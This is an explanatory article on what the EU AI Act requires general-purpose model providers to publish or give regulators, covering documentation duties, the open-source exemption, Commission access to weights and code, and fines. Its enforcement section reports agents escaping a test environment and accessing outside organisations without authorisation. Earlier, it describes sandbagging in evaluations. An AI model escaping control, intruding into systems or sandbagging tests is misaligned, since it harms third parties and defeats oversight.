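# Does the EU AI Act force companies to disclose model weights or source code?

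## The two claims and the terms they turn on

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744). Much of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications, which it sorts by risk. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models. These models, such as large language models, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

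People often confuse two claims about the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The first is that companies must publish their models' weights or source code. This is false, because no provision of the Act requires a company to publish either.

The other claim is that companies must hand their weights or source code to regulators. This is also false as a description of routine duties, which only require companies to keep written documentation ready for regulators. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a company to open a model to an evaluation. The Act mentions source code in connection with these evaluations, and since August 2026 the Commission's procedural rules have named model weights as well.

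### Weights, source code, training data and documentation

Meta's Llama, a family of large language models, is a useful example because Meta has released some parts of it and withheld others. The Act does not define an AI model as such. In *Open source and AI*, the French consultancy inno³ infers from the Act's text that a model consists of its architecture, its parameters (including the weights) and the code that runs it.

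The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and they determine what it does. The Act's model rules typically start to apply at about a billion parameters, and the larger Llama models have many times that. Nobody can learn much by reading these numbers, but anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, train it further on new material or remove its built-in refusals. Meta lets people download Llama's weights.

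Source code is the human-readable text of the programs that train, run or serve the model. It is separate from the weights, which store what the model learned in training, so a company could publish either one and keep the other secret.

Training data is the text, images or other material the model learned from. In an article on open-source AI, EuroProspects accuses large providers of passing off open-weight models as open-source while hiding their training data, and gives Llama as the best-known case.

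Documentation is a written description of all this. The version that goes to regulators covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models. Someone who read such a file on Llama would learn a lot about how Meta built the model, but could not use the file to run it.

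It also matters whether a company must publish its weights or code, supply them on request, or let someone inspect them. When Meta put Llama's weights online, it permanently gave up control of them, since it cannot recall the copies. Supplying something on request gives a copy to one recipient, who becomes responsible for guarding it. Inspection need not involve handing over a copy. An evaluator might send test questions to a model through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), or read code on the company's own machines, and leave with only notes.

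The distinction between publication and supervised inspection matters a great deal to a company that sells access to a model and treats the weights as its most valuable secret. Publication would end that business, whereas a supervised inspection might take some staff time and cause some worry about leaks. The distinction hardly matters for the weights of a model like Llama, which are already public.

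### The actors and the timetable

The Act places the model duties on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Meta, for example, is the provider of Llama. According to the European Commission, providers can include companies outside the EU and companies that offer their models only through an API or a cloud service. A company can therefore be a provider even if its weights have never left its own servers.

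A downstream provider builds someone else's model into its own AI system, such as a customer-service chatbot that runs on Llama. Adapting the model does not normally make the company the provider of a new model. On the Commission's reading, it does so only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Some of the Act's duties apply only to models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

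The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities mainly supervise AI systems in their own countries. If they need information about the model underneath a system, they can ask the AI Office to request it. Requests about general-purpose models therefore go through one office in Brussels, although the word "regulators" in the second claim suggests that many agencies could each demand a company's code.

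Three dates matter for reading any statement about these rules:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties of model providers began to apply. For the first year the AI Office offered to work with providers that had signed the code of practice, a voluntary route to showing compliance, and promised not to treat an incomplete start as a breach of the code.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported the next day.
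- **2 August 2027:** models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date.

The first use of the new powers was more modest than the second claim would suggest. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in August 2026 that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, a smaller step than ordering them to open a model.

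### Where the claims appear

Neither claim has a known originator. A reader could easily get either one from scattered sentences, some wrong and others only loosely worded.

The European Open Source AI Index, a project that rates how open AI models are, states the first claim most plainly. An undated guide on its site says that the Act relaxes some paperwork for open-source models but "still requires model creators to disclose model architecture, weights, and training procedures". This gets the rule backwards, because publishing the weights is a condition of being exempt from the paperwork. *Recital 104* of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, says that providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights public should benefit from certain exceptions. A provider can keep its weights private, but it then has to file the paperwork.

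A condition for the exemption is easy to mistake for a duty on everybody when it is quoted out of context. For example, the law firm Steptoe writes in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* that a model's parameters, including weights, "must be made publicly available". This is correct in the original, where it appears in a list of what a provider must do to qualify for the exemption.

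The same claim also arises from the Act's requirement of a public summary of the content used for training. The newspaper Dawn stayed close to this when it reported that developers must give details about what content they used. Two shorter descriptions suggest that a company must release the material itself. The compliance company Modulos headlined a blog post of 23 January 2024 *EU AI Act: Open Source LLMs must disclose their training data*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a US trade group, described the duty as "the sharing of training content" in *2023 Key Threats to Digital Trade* (2024), a paper current as of 1 February 2024.

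The wording became looser still when the duties began to apply. The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025), published on 4 August 2025, says developers "must disclose how their models work". The report does not mention weights or code, so it does not make the first claim, but it also omits who receives the information. The public gets the summary of training content, while the technical account of how a model works goes to downstream providers and, on request, to the AI Office. A reader who does not know this can reasonably conclude that companies have to reveal how their models work to everyone, and then take "disclose the training data" to mean "disclose the model".

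American trade associations would likely be the first to object if the Act required companies to publish weights or code. In October 2025, several of them sent the US Trade Representative lists of foreign trade barriers. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025) described the training summary correctly and worried that it might expose trade secrets, but alleged no duty to publish weights or code. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) made four complaints about the Act, including its broad definition of AI and its unclear risk levels, but none concerned weights or code. The lack of such a complaint in either filing is some evidence that the Act imposes no such duty, though the second filing is weaker evidence because parts of it still treat the Act as a proposal awaiting adoption.

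The second claim has a longer written record, and more of that record is accurate. On 21 March 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to senior American and EU officials about the draft Act, which was still under negotiation. It objected to "the extensive access that regulators may be granted to companies' source code", arguing that code and data held by regulators would attract hackers and industrial spies. But the Chamber wrote "may" and discussed such access as something lawmakers might find necessary in exceptional, high-risk cases, so it was not asserting that every company must hand over its code.

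Three years later, the Commission published draft procedural rules for enforcing the Act. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) accurately reported that the draft would give the Commission the power to "access and inspect" general-purpose models, including source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. In the same week, the trade publication PPC Land (2026) wrote that readers could now see how the authorities intended to "knock on their door, request their source code, and ultimately issue a fine". That sentence makes a request for source code sound like a stage of every case. Further down, the same article explains that source code is one of several possible kinds of access, which also include ordinary use through an API, and that the Commission has to specify in a decision which kind it wants.

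By late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) was describing the Commission's powers as powers "to demand frontier model access", which is a fair summary. A few small changes turn that summary into "companies must hand over their code". A power that the Commission may use becomes a duty that always applies, access becomes a transfer, and the evaluation is left out, although the Commission cannot order access without one.

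### Earlier drafts and trade agreements

Some of the confusion may also come from earlier versions of the law. The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained a rule on source code, but it applied to high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores exams or screens job applicants. The company would have had to give the authorities access to the code if they needed it to check whether such a system complied and gave reasons for the request. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

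In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version, which referred to the trained model and its parameters (the weights) instead of source code, and allowed access only after other ways of checking had failed. The final Act went back to source code for high-risk systems but kept access as a last resort. Neither draft would have made anyone publish code or weights. Someone who remembers a headline about source code from those years may well be applying a rule about high-risk systems, such as exam-scoring software, to ChatGPT.

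Trade policy also shaped this rule. Digital trade agreements often include a clause that bars governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, source code" (Blavatnik School of Government, *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy*, 2024). Before the Commission proposed the Act, Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, warned in a study that the EU's support for such clauses would limit its ability to regulate AI (summarised by the university in *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation*, 2021). Irion later obtained internal Commission documents through a freedom of information request. According to the news report *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, the documents show that the Commission's trade department made several requests about the draft Act, and that a digital trade agreement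 led to narrower access for authorities and outside auditors.

The EU has kept signing agreements with such clauses. The text of its agreement with India, published in February 2026, broadly bans requirements to transfer source code or give access to it, with narrow exceptions, according to Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance*.

In this literature, "disclosure" can mean either publishing code or showing it privately to a regulator. In April 2024 a group of American business associations complained to Congress, without naming the AI Act, about foreign measures "forcing disclosure of source code and/or algorithms". Their memorandum, *USTR's Flawed Approach to Digital Trade* (2024), praises the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada for prohibiting such measures. A footnote quotes the agreement's exception, which lets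 a regulator require a company to make source code available for a specific investigation or inspection, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

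## What a provider must publish, give to customers and keep ready for regulators

Article 53(1) of the Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four routine duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, a provider must:

- write technical documentation of the model, keep it up to date and supply it to the AI Office and national authorities on request (point a);
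- give information about the model to downstream providers (point b);
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining (point c);
- publish a summary of the content used for training, written to the AI Office's template (point d).

The summary is the only document on this list that a provider must publish. Article 53 requires the provider to have a copyright policy but not to make it public. Weights and source code do not appear in any of the four points.

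### Documentation for the authorities

Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of parameters, the kinds of input and output it handles, its licence and how it is distributed. A more detailed part covers the training process and the reasons for the main design choices, the origin, amount and selection of the data, the computing power and time used for training, and the model's energy consumption. The required detail depends on the model's size and risk.

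The annex requires the provider to state the "number of parameters", not to disclose the parameters themselves. The *Model Documentation Form*, which comes with the code of practice and which providers can fill in to meet this duty, gives 7.3 × 10^10 (73 billion) as a sample answer. The weights of a model that size would take up about 146 gigabytes if stored at two bytes each, as is common. The annex also mentions "the relevance of the different parameters", but as part of a description of the training process, for which the form recommends 400 words.

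Two other fields of the form relate more directly to the model's files. One is for evidence that the model is authentic, such as a secure hash, which is a short string of characters computed from a file. Anyone who already has a copy of the weights can use the hash to check that the copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. The other field is for extra assets such as training data and training code, but the provider lists only those it already makes available.

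Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe how they evaluated the model and what they found, how they tested it by trying to make it misbehave and how they then adapted it, and, where applicable, how the system's software components fit together. The description of the software is the closest the routine paperwork comes to source code, but a diagram with a few pages of explanation would presumably be enough.

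All of this stays with the provider until the AI Office asks for it. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), a request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary for the task. Officials who receive the information must keep it confidential. Companies that sign the code keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

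### Information for customers

Downstream providers receive a shorter description. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists its minimum contents, which overlap with Annex XI: the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence, and type and origin of training data. The list also includes practical details, such as how the model works with other software and how much text it can take in at once. It omits computing power, energy use and the reasons for design choices. A company building a customer-service chatbot needs to know what the model can and cannot do, but has little use for energy figures.

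The Model Documentation Form uses three columns of tick boxes to show which of these items go to the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. All three get a description of the architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words. Only the AI Office and national authorities get the account of the training process, and only downstream providers get the hardware and software requirements.

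For some facts, the form gives different audiences different levels of detail. The AI Office gets the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers get a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. For training compute, the AI Office gets two significant figures, national authorities get the order of magnitude, and downstream providers get nothing. Annex XII lists the number of parameters without mentioning ranges, so a customer of a company that follows the code may learn less than the wording of the Act suggests.

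Providers must offer the downstream information without waiting for a request. If a customer needs more to integrate the model or comply with the Act, signatories of the code must normally answer within 14 days, although they can still protect trade secrets. A customer that thinks a provider has broken the rules can complain to the European Commission, which describes the procedure in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation, but does not require it.

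### The public summary

The training-content summary is the only one of these documents written for the public. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summary confirms that providers must use a set template, and that this duty also applies to open-source models. A provider must publish the summary by the time the model goes on the EU market, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model to the public.

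The template has a section identifying the provider and the model, a section on data sources, and a section on how the provider dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that the amount of detail varies by source, partly to protect trade secrets:

- **Public datasets:** the provider names and links to each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind (text, images and so on).
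- **Scraped websites:** the provider names its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), describes what they collected and when, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
- **Licensed data:** the provider states whether it has licensing deals and what kinds of material they cover. It does not have to name its partners.
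- **Other private datasets:** the provider names those that are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.
- **User data and synthetic data:** the provider describes the services that supplied user data, and names the general-purpose models on the market that generated synthetic data.

The template does not require a list of individual works or the exact mix of sources. The mix is valuable to competitors because it is part of how the model was made. Providers give the amount of data only in three very broad bands. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. So the duty does not extend to publishing the training data, let alone the model. The term "source code" appears in the template only as an example of the kinds of text a model may have been trained on.

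### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) exempts a provider from the two documentation duties in Article 53(1)(a) and (b) if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. To qualify, the provider must also publish the model's parameters, "including the weights", and information on its architecture and use.

The open-source exemption is fairly narrow. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, written for the Linux Foundation Europe, that providers charging for a model should not benefit from it, though simply posting the model in an open repository does not count as charging. Open-source providers from outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. Providers that qualify still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and the exemption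 does not cover models with systemic risk.

Article 53(2) probably explains much of the first claim, since no other part of Article 53 mentions weights. The mistaken sentence on the European Open Source AI Index's site listed architecture, weights and training procedures. The first two are in Article 53(2), while the training process is in Annex XI, so the sentence seems to mix the conditions for the exemption with the paperwork the exemption removes. This is an inference from the wording, since the Index does not explain where the sentence came from. Article 53(2) is a weaker explanation for the belief that companies must publish source code. It does not mention source code, although readers could easily get that idea from the term "open-source licence".

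The exemption seems unlikely to push companies into publishing their weights to avoid the documentation. The recommended answer lengths in the Model Documentation Form add up to about 3,000 words. Gathering the figures and keeping them current takes more work than that length implies, but a company that makes its money by selling access to its model would hardly give the model away to avoid that work. For the most capable models, the exemption creates no such incentive, because their providers owe the documentation whether or not they publish the weights.

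### A closed and an open model compared

OpenAI has not published the weights of its model GPT-6 Astra. Apertus-70B, from the Swiss AI Initiative, has 70 billion parameters and publicly available weights. The table is based on three assumptions: GPT-6 Astra is a model with systemic risk, Apertus-70B is not, and the Apertus licence meets the terms of Article 53(2). The table follows the Model Documentation Form where the form is more specific than the Act. "On request" means available to the authorities when the AI Office asks.

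| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not required | Public, as a condition of the exemption |
| Source code | Not required | Not required |
| Architecture | Downstream and on request | Public, as a condition of the exemption |
| Number of parameters | Range downstream, exact figure on request | No separate duty, but anyone can count them in the published weights |
| Information on use | Downstream and on request | Public, as a condition of the exemption |
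| Training process and design choices | On request | Not required |
| Computing power and energy | On request | Not required |
| Evaluations and adversarial tests | On request | Not required |
| Type and origin of training data | Downstream and on request, with an outline in the public summary | Outline in the public summary |
| Copyright policy | Required, but need not be public | Required, but need not be public |
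| Training-content summary | Public | Public |

"Not required" refers to these routine duties, since the Commission can also ask either provider for additional information under Article 91.

If the Swiss AI Initiative trained a successor large enough to count as a model with systemic risk, it would have to produce all the documentation in the GPT-6 Astra column, even if anyone could download the weights. OpenAI would likewise still have to produce that documentation if it published GPT-6 Astra's weights.

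### What providers have disclosed

The published summaries illustrate how far this duty is from disclosing a model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market. OpenAI ticked the highest band for every type of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages), and one crawler, GPTBot. It also disclosed that three of its earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, had generated some of the training data.

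The document contains no weights, code or parameter count, none of which the template requires. The template does require the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI gave categories such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals" instead of naming websites. OpenAI ticked neither yes nor no on the question of whether it had licensing agreements with rightsholders. It added a box marked "Other" and described its partnerships in general terms.

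Smaller developers published earlier and often in more detail. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, for Apertus, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, the Polish model Bielik and the image model Bria 3.2. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled as a summary. Bielik's developers reported using Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. Bria AI reported training only on licensed data, so it had relatively little to disclose.

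The large companies had new models to report on. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* points out that OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the duty began in August 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 that November, each with only a very brief description of the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, just before enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Both are marked as first versions.

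The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the January study's authors work, has continued to track the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, gave most summaries about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and many summaries were hard to find. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker had 80 summaries and a preliminary list of 46 models whose summaries were missing. Apertus had an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra had a C+ and a D+.

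Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary on up to 242 points, weighted by their own view of what matters, and count optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteer more. A provider could do everything the Act requires and still miss the top grade, so these grades are not findings that a company broke the law. The missing domain lists are more serious, because the template plainly requires them. Even under this strict grading, which checks for details about training data, a company does not lose marks for keeping its weights and code secret.

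The Commission's AI Office is also investigating compliance with the summary duty, according to the AI Accountability Lab, which cites a Euractiv report. On 24 August 2026 the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their safety and security duties under Article 55. Mätzler concludes that the Office now expects providers to have drafted their documentation.

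## How the Commission can obtain access to source code and weights

The Commission can order access to source code or weights only as part of an evaluation, and it will usually have to ask for written information first. A full case would go through these steps:

1. The Commission requests documents or other information from the provider under Article 91 of the Act.
2. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about how it tests the model and limits its risks.
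3. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.
4. The Commission adopts an access decision under Article 92.
5. The AI Office, or independent experts appointed by the Commission, evaluates the model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, an information request can cover the documentation a provider already has to keep, plus "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. An argument that this includes source code seems unlikely to hold up, because the Commission could then demand the code at the first step and the conditions in Article 92 would serve little purpose.

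According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check whether a provider is meeting its obligations if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level without an earlier information request, but only for models with systemic risk. The Act mentions an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts as a typical reason for such an investigation, but does not require one. The Commission could therefore evaluate a smaller model such as Apertus-70B only if the provider's written answers had left doubts about compliance.

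The Commission must consult the Board, but the Board has no veto. The structured dialogue is optional, and the Commission does not need to open formal proceedings against the company first. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 allows the Commission to access a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but does not mention weights. The procedural regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), does mention them. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

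Article 2 of the procedural regulation says access may include:

- APIs and "internal access", which the regulation does not define;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model.

Access may also include, but is not limited to, everything the provider's own employees can do. At a large developer, some employees can presumably retrain the model or run versions without the usual safeguards.

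The main limit is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the Commission wants to know whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, it can send questions through an API. If it wants to know how easily someone who stole the model could remove those refusals, it might need to retrain the model, which would be a much better reason to ask for the weights. But the regulation does not rank the kinds of access or require the Commission to try an API first.

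The access decision must specify the technical means of access, the model components to be accessed and the conditions. It can set minimum speeds, so a provider could not comply by offering an API too slow for serious testing. More generally, providers may not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

### Whether access can mean a copy

Neither the Act nor the procedural regulation settles whether the Commission can demand a copy of the weights or code, or only inspect them on the provider's systems.

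Several details suggest that the Commission would inspect source code and weights on the provider's systems rather than receive copies. A provider cannot send the Commission its hosting infrastructure, and employees normally work with a model on the company's own systems. The Commission can also tell a provider to stop logging the Commission's activity, which matters mainly if that activity takes place where the provider could record it. When the EU wrote new rules for AI systems in July 2026, it expressly allowed officials to copy data during inspections, but Article 92 has no such wording.

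On the other hand, the Commission sets the conditions of access, and the list of what it may ask for is open-ended. If it wanted to retrain a model on dangerous material and the provider refused to allow this on its servers, the Commission could argue that the refusal impeded the evaluation and that it needed a copy of the model. The provider could reply that "access" does not mean delivery, and offer access on a secure machine at its own premises instead.

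The procedural regulation does mention source code, but as evidence that a provider can choose to submit in its defence. Article 7 lists it among the things a provider might send when it answers the Commission's preliminary findings before a fine.

It seems more natural to read "access" as inspection, and the Commission would need an unusually good justification to demand a copy. But on-site inspection depends on the provider's cooperation, because Article 92 does not give officials a right to enter the provider's premises. The regulation also does not specify what happens when a model runs on another company's servers, or how long access may last.

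### The dispute over the legal basis

The Commission published a draft of the procedural regulation in March 2026, and industry groups objected to the list the following month. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted that Article 92 is "deliberately open-ended" but argued that the draft went well beyond the Article's wording. It wanted the Commission to remove source code and weights from the list. The legal objection is weak for source code, which the Act explicitly mentions. On source code, BSA argued instead that access would add little and might expose secrets to competitors.

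BSA pointed out that the code of practice lets outside evaluators use an API, test on the company's premises or work on secure hardware, without requiring access to weights. The comparison is limited because the code covers evaluations that a company arranges itself, whereas the Commission may be checking whether that company's account is true.

The trade group CCIA Europe called the proposed access "unlimited" and "clearly disproportionate" in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It wanted API access to be the preferred method and deeper access a last resort.

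The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, took the opposite view. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) argued that the list clarifies a power the Commission already has and would make long legal battles less likely. Uuk's main example was a test of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had limited information about the model and warned that its test could not reliably catch "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Uuk concluded that evaluators would have needed to see the model's internal reasoning. This is a good argument for giving evaluators more than ordinary API access, but a company can show them the reasoning a model writes out without giving them its weights.

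The institute has the better legal argument on weights. Article 92 gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the weights are a central part of any model. The word "including" also suggests that source code is only one example of what the Commission can access. BSA's objections are stronger on hosting infrastructure, which may belong to a cloud company that is not under investigation.

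The final text in July kept the disputed list but made some concessions:

| Objection to the March draft | July text |
|---|---|
| BSA: remove source code and weights | Both remain |
| BSA: no test of whether access is necessary | Access must be "appropriate" and cover the elements "necessary" for the evaluation's objectives |
| BSA: require a structured dialogue first | Still optional |
| BSA: cover only infrastructure that the provider controls | No such limit |
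| CCIA Europe: make deeper access a last resort | No such rule |
| CCIA Europe: let providers suggest how to share real-time data | The Commission may invite suggestions |
| CCIA Europe: allow at least four weeks, not 14 days, to answer preliminary findings | At least 21 days |

A provider that receives an access decision could challenge it in the EU courts and argue in the same case that the procedural regulation goes further than the Act allows. The Commission can rely on the regulation unless a court rules against it.

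### The fine for refusing

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to give access for an evaluation as one of four reasons for fining a provider. The maximum fine for each is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million.

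Some secondary sources give a lower maximum fine for refusing information or access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), for example, puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. These numbers probably come from Article 99, which sets that maximum for giving authorities misleading information about AI systems. They do not appear in Article 101.

The Commission can fine only providers that acted intentionally or negligently, and must first give them an opportunity to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

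A company that refused to open its model could be fined and could also lose access to the EU market. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act, it can keep a model off the market even before opening proceedings. For most large developers, that would probably be a bigger threat than the fine, which a rich company might in theory prefer to pay. The Act and the procedural regulation also mention periodic penalties, which build up until a company complies, but neither sets an amount or a procedure for imposing them on model providers. Uuk pointed this out about the draft, and the July text did not change it.

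### Enforcement up to December 2026

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to cooperate. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, according to the title of IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission also wanted access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had raised cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Commissioner Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary", and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed" once the AI Office had its enforcement powers.

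The Commission started with written questions, sending information requests on 24 August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler notes that each was titled "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, a company does not have to answer a simple request. But Article 91 does not distinguish between simple requests and those a company must answer, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

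On 31 July, two days before it gained its powers, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

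Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) wrote in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. A formal alert from the panel would give the AI Office a reason to evaluate a model for systemic risk.

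In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, no access decision against these or any other providers was publicly known. The Commission does not have to publish such decisions, so an unreported one could exist.

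Even in a formal investigation, the Commission would need one of the two grounds in Article 92 to order access to weights or code, and it might get what it needed from further documents instead. The Act's research exemption could also be an obstacle, since Constantin reports that some lawyers think it covers the companies' internal testing. An order for access to an unreleased model would be particularly open to challenge, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release.

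### Separate rules for AI systems

The Act has a different rule on source code for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the responsible authority, usually a national one, can see a system's source code only if it makes a reasoned request and needs the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or these must have proved insufficient.

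An authority investigating the recruitment software would therefore have to start with the documentation, the training data and tests of the software. CCIA Europe wanted this kind of last-resort rule for general-purpose models. Article 74 does not mention weights.

The power has little practical use for now because authorities have no binding requirements to check the code against. The Digital Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

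The Omnibus also made the AI Office the supervisor of some AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities would normally still supervise a customer-service chatbot that a company other than Meta builds on Llama.

New Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over these systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page, which reproduces the legal text, the AI Office can use the source-code power in Article 74. That power applies only to high-risk systems and under the same two conditions. The AI Office can make a simple request, which a company may decline, or issue a binding decision.

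Article 75a also gives the AI Office broader powers to enter a company's premises in the EU, examine data, take copies and order the company to provide access to its AI system. Officials might come across source code this way even if the conditions in Article 74 were not met. According to an explanatory paragraph in the EUR-Lex text, the AI Office may not use a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one. This suggests officials could not use an inspection just to get around the source-code conditions, although Article 75a does not say so directly. It is also unclear whether the "data" they can examine in an inspection could include the weights of the model inside a system.

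Articles 75b to 75d cover commitments, penalties and companies' procedural rights, and give the Commission no further access to code. But Article 75c allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, including for companies that refuse an inspection. The Commission published draft rules for these cases in October 2026. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), they cover companies' access to the evidence against them and the time limits for fines.

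## What protects weights and code once a regulator has access

The main safeguard is Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which requires everyone involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. This includes the Commission, national authorities, the bodies that certify high-risk systems and others such as outside experts. The article expressly protects trade secrets, "including source code".

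Unpublished weights would almost certainly count as a trade secret, although Article 78 does not mention them. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/943) sets three conditions: the information must not be generally known, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. GPT-6 Astra's weights presumably meet all three, but Llama's do not, because anyone can download them.

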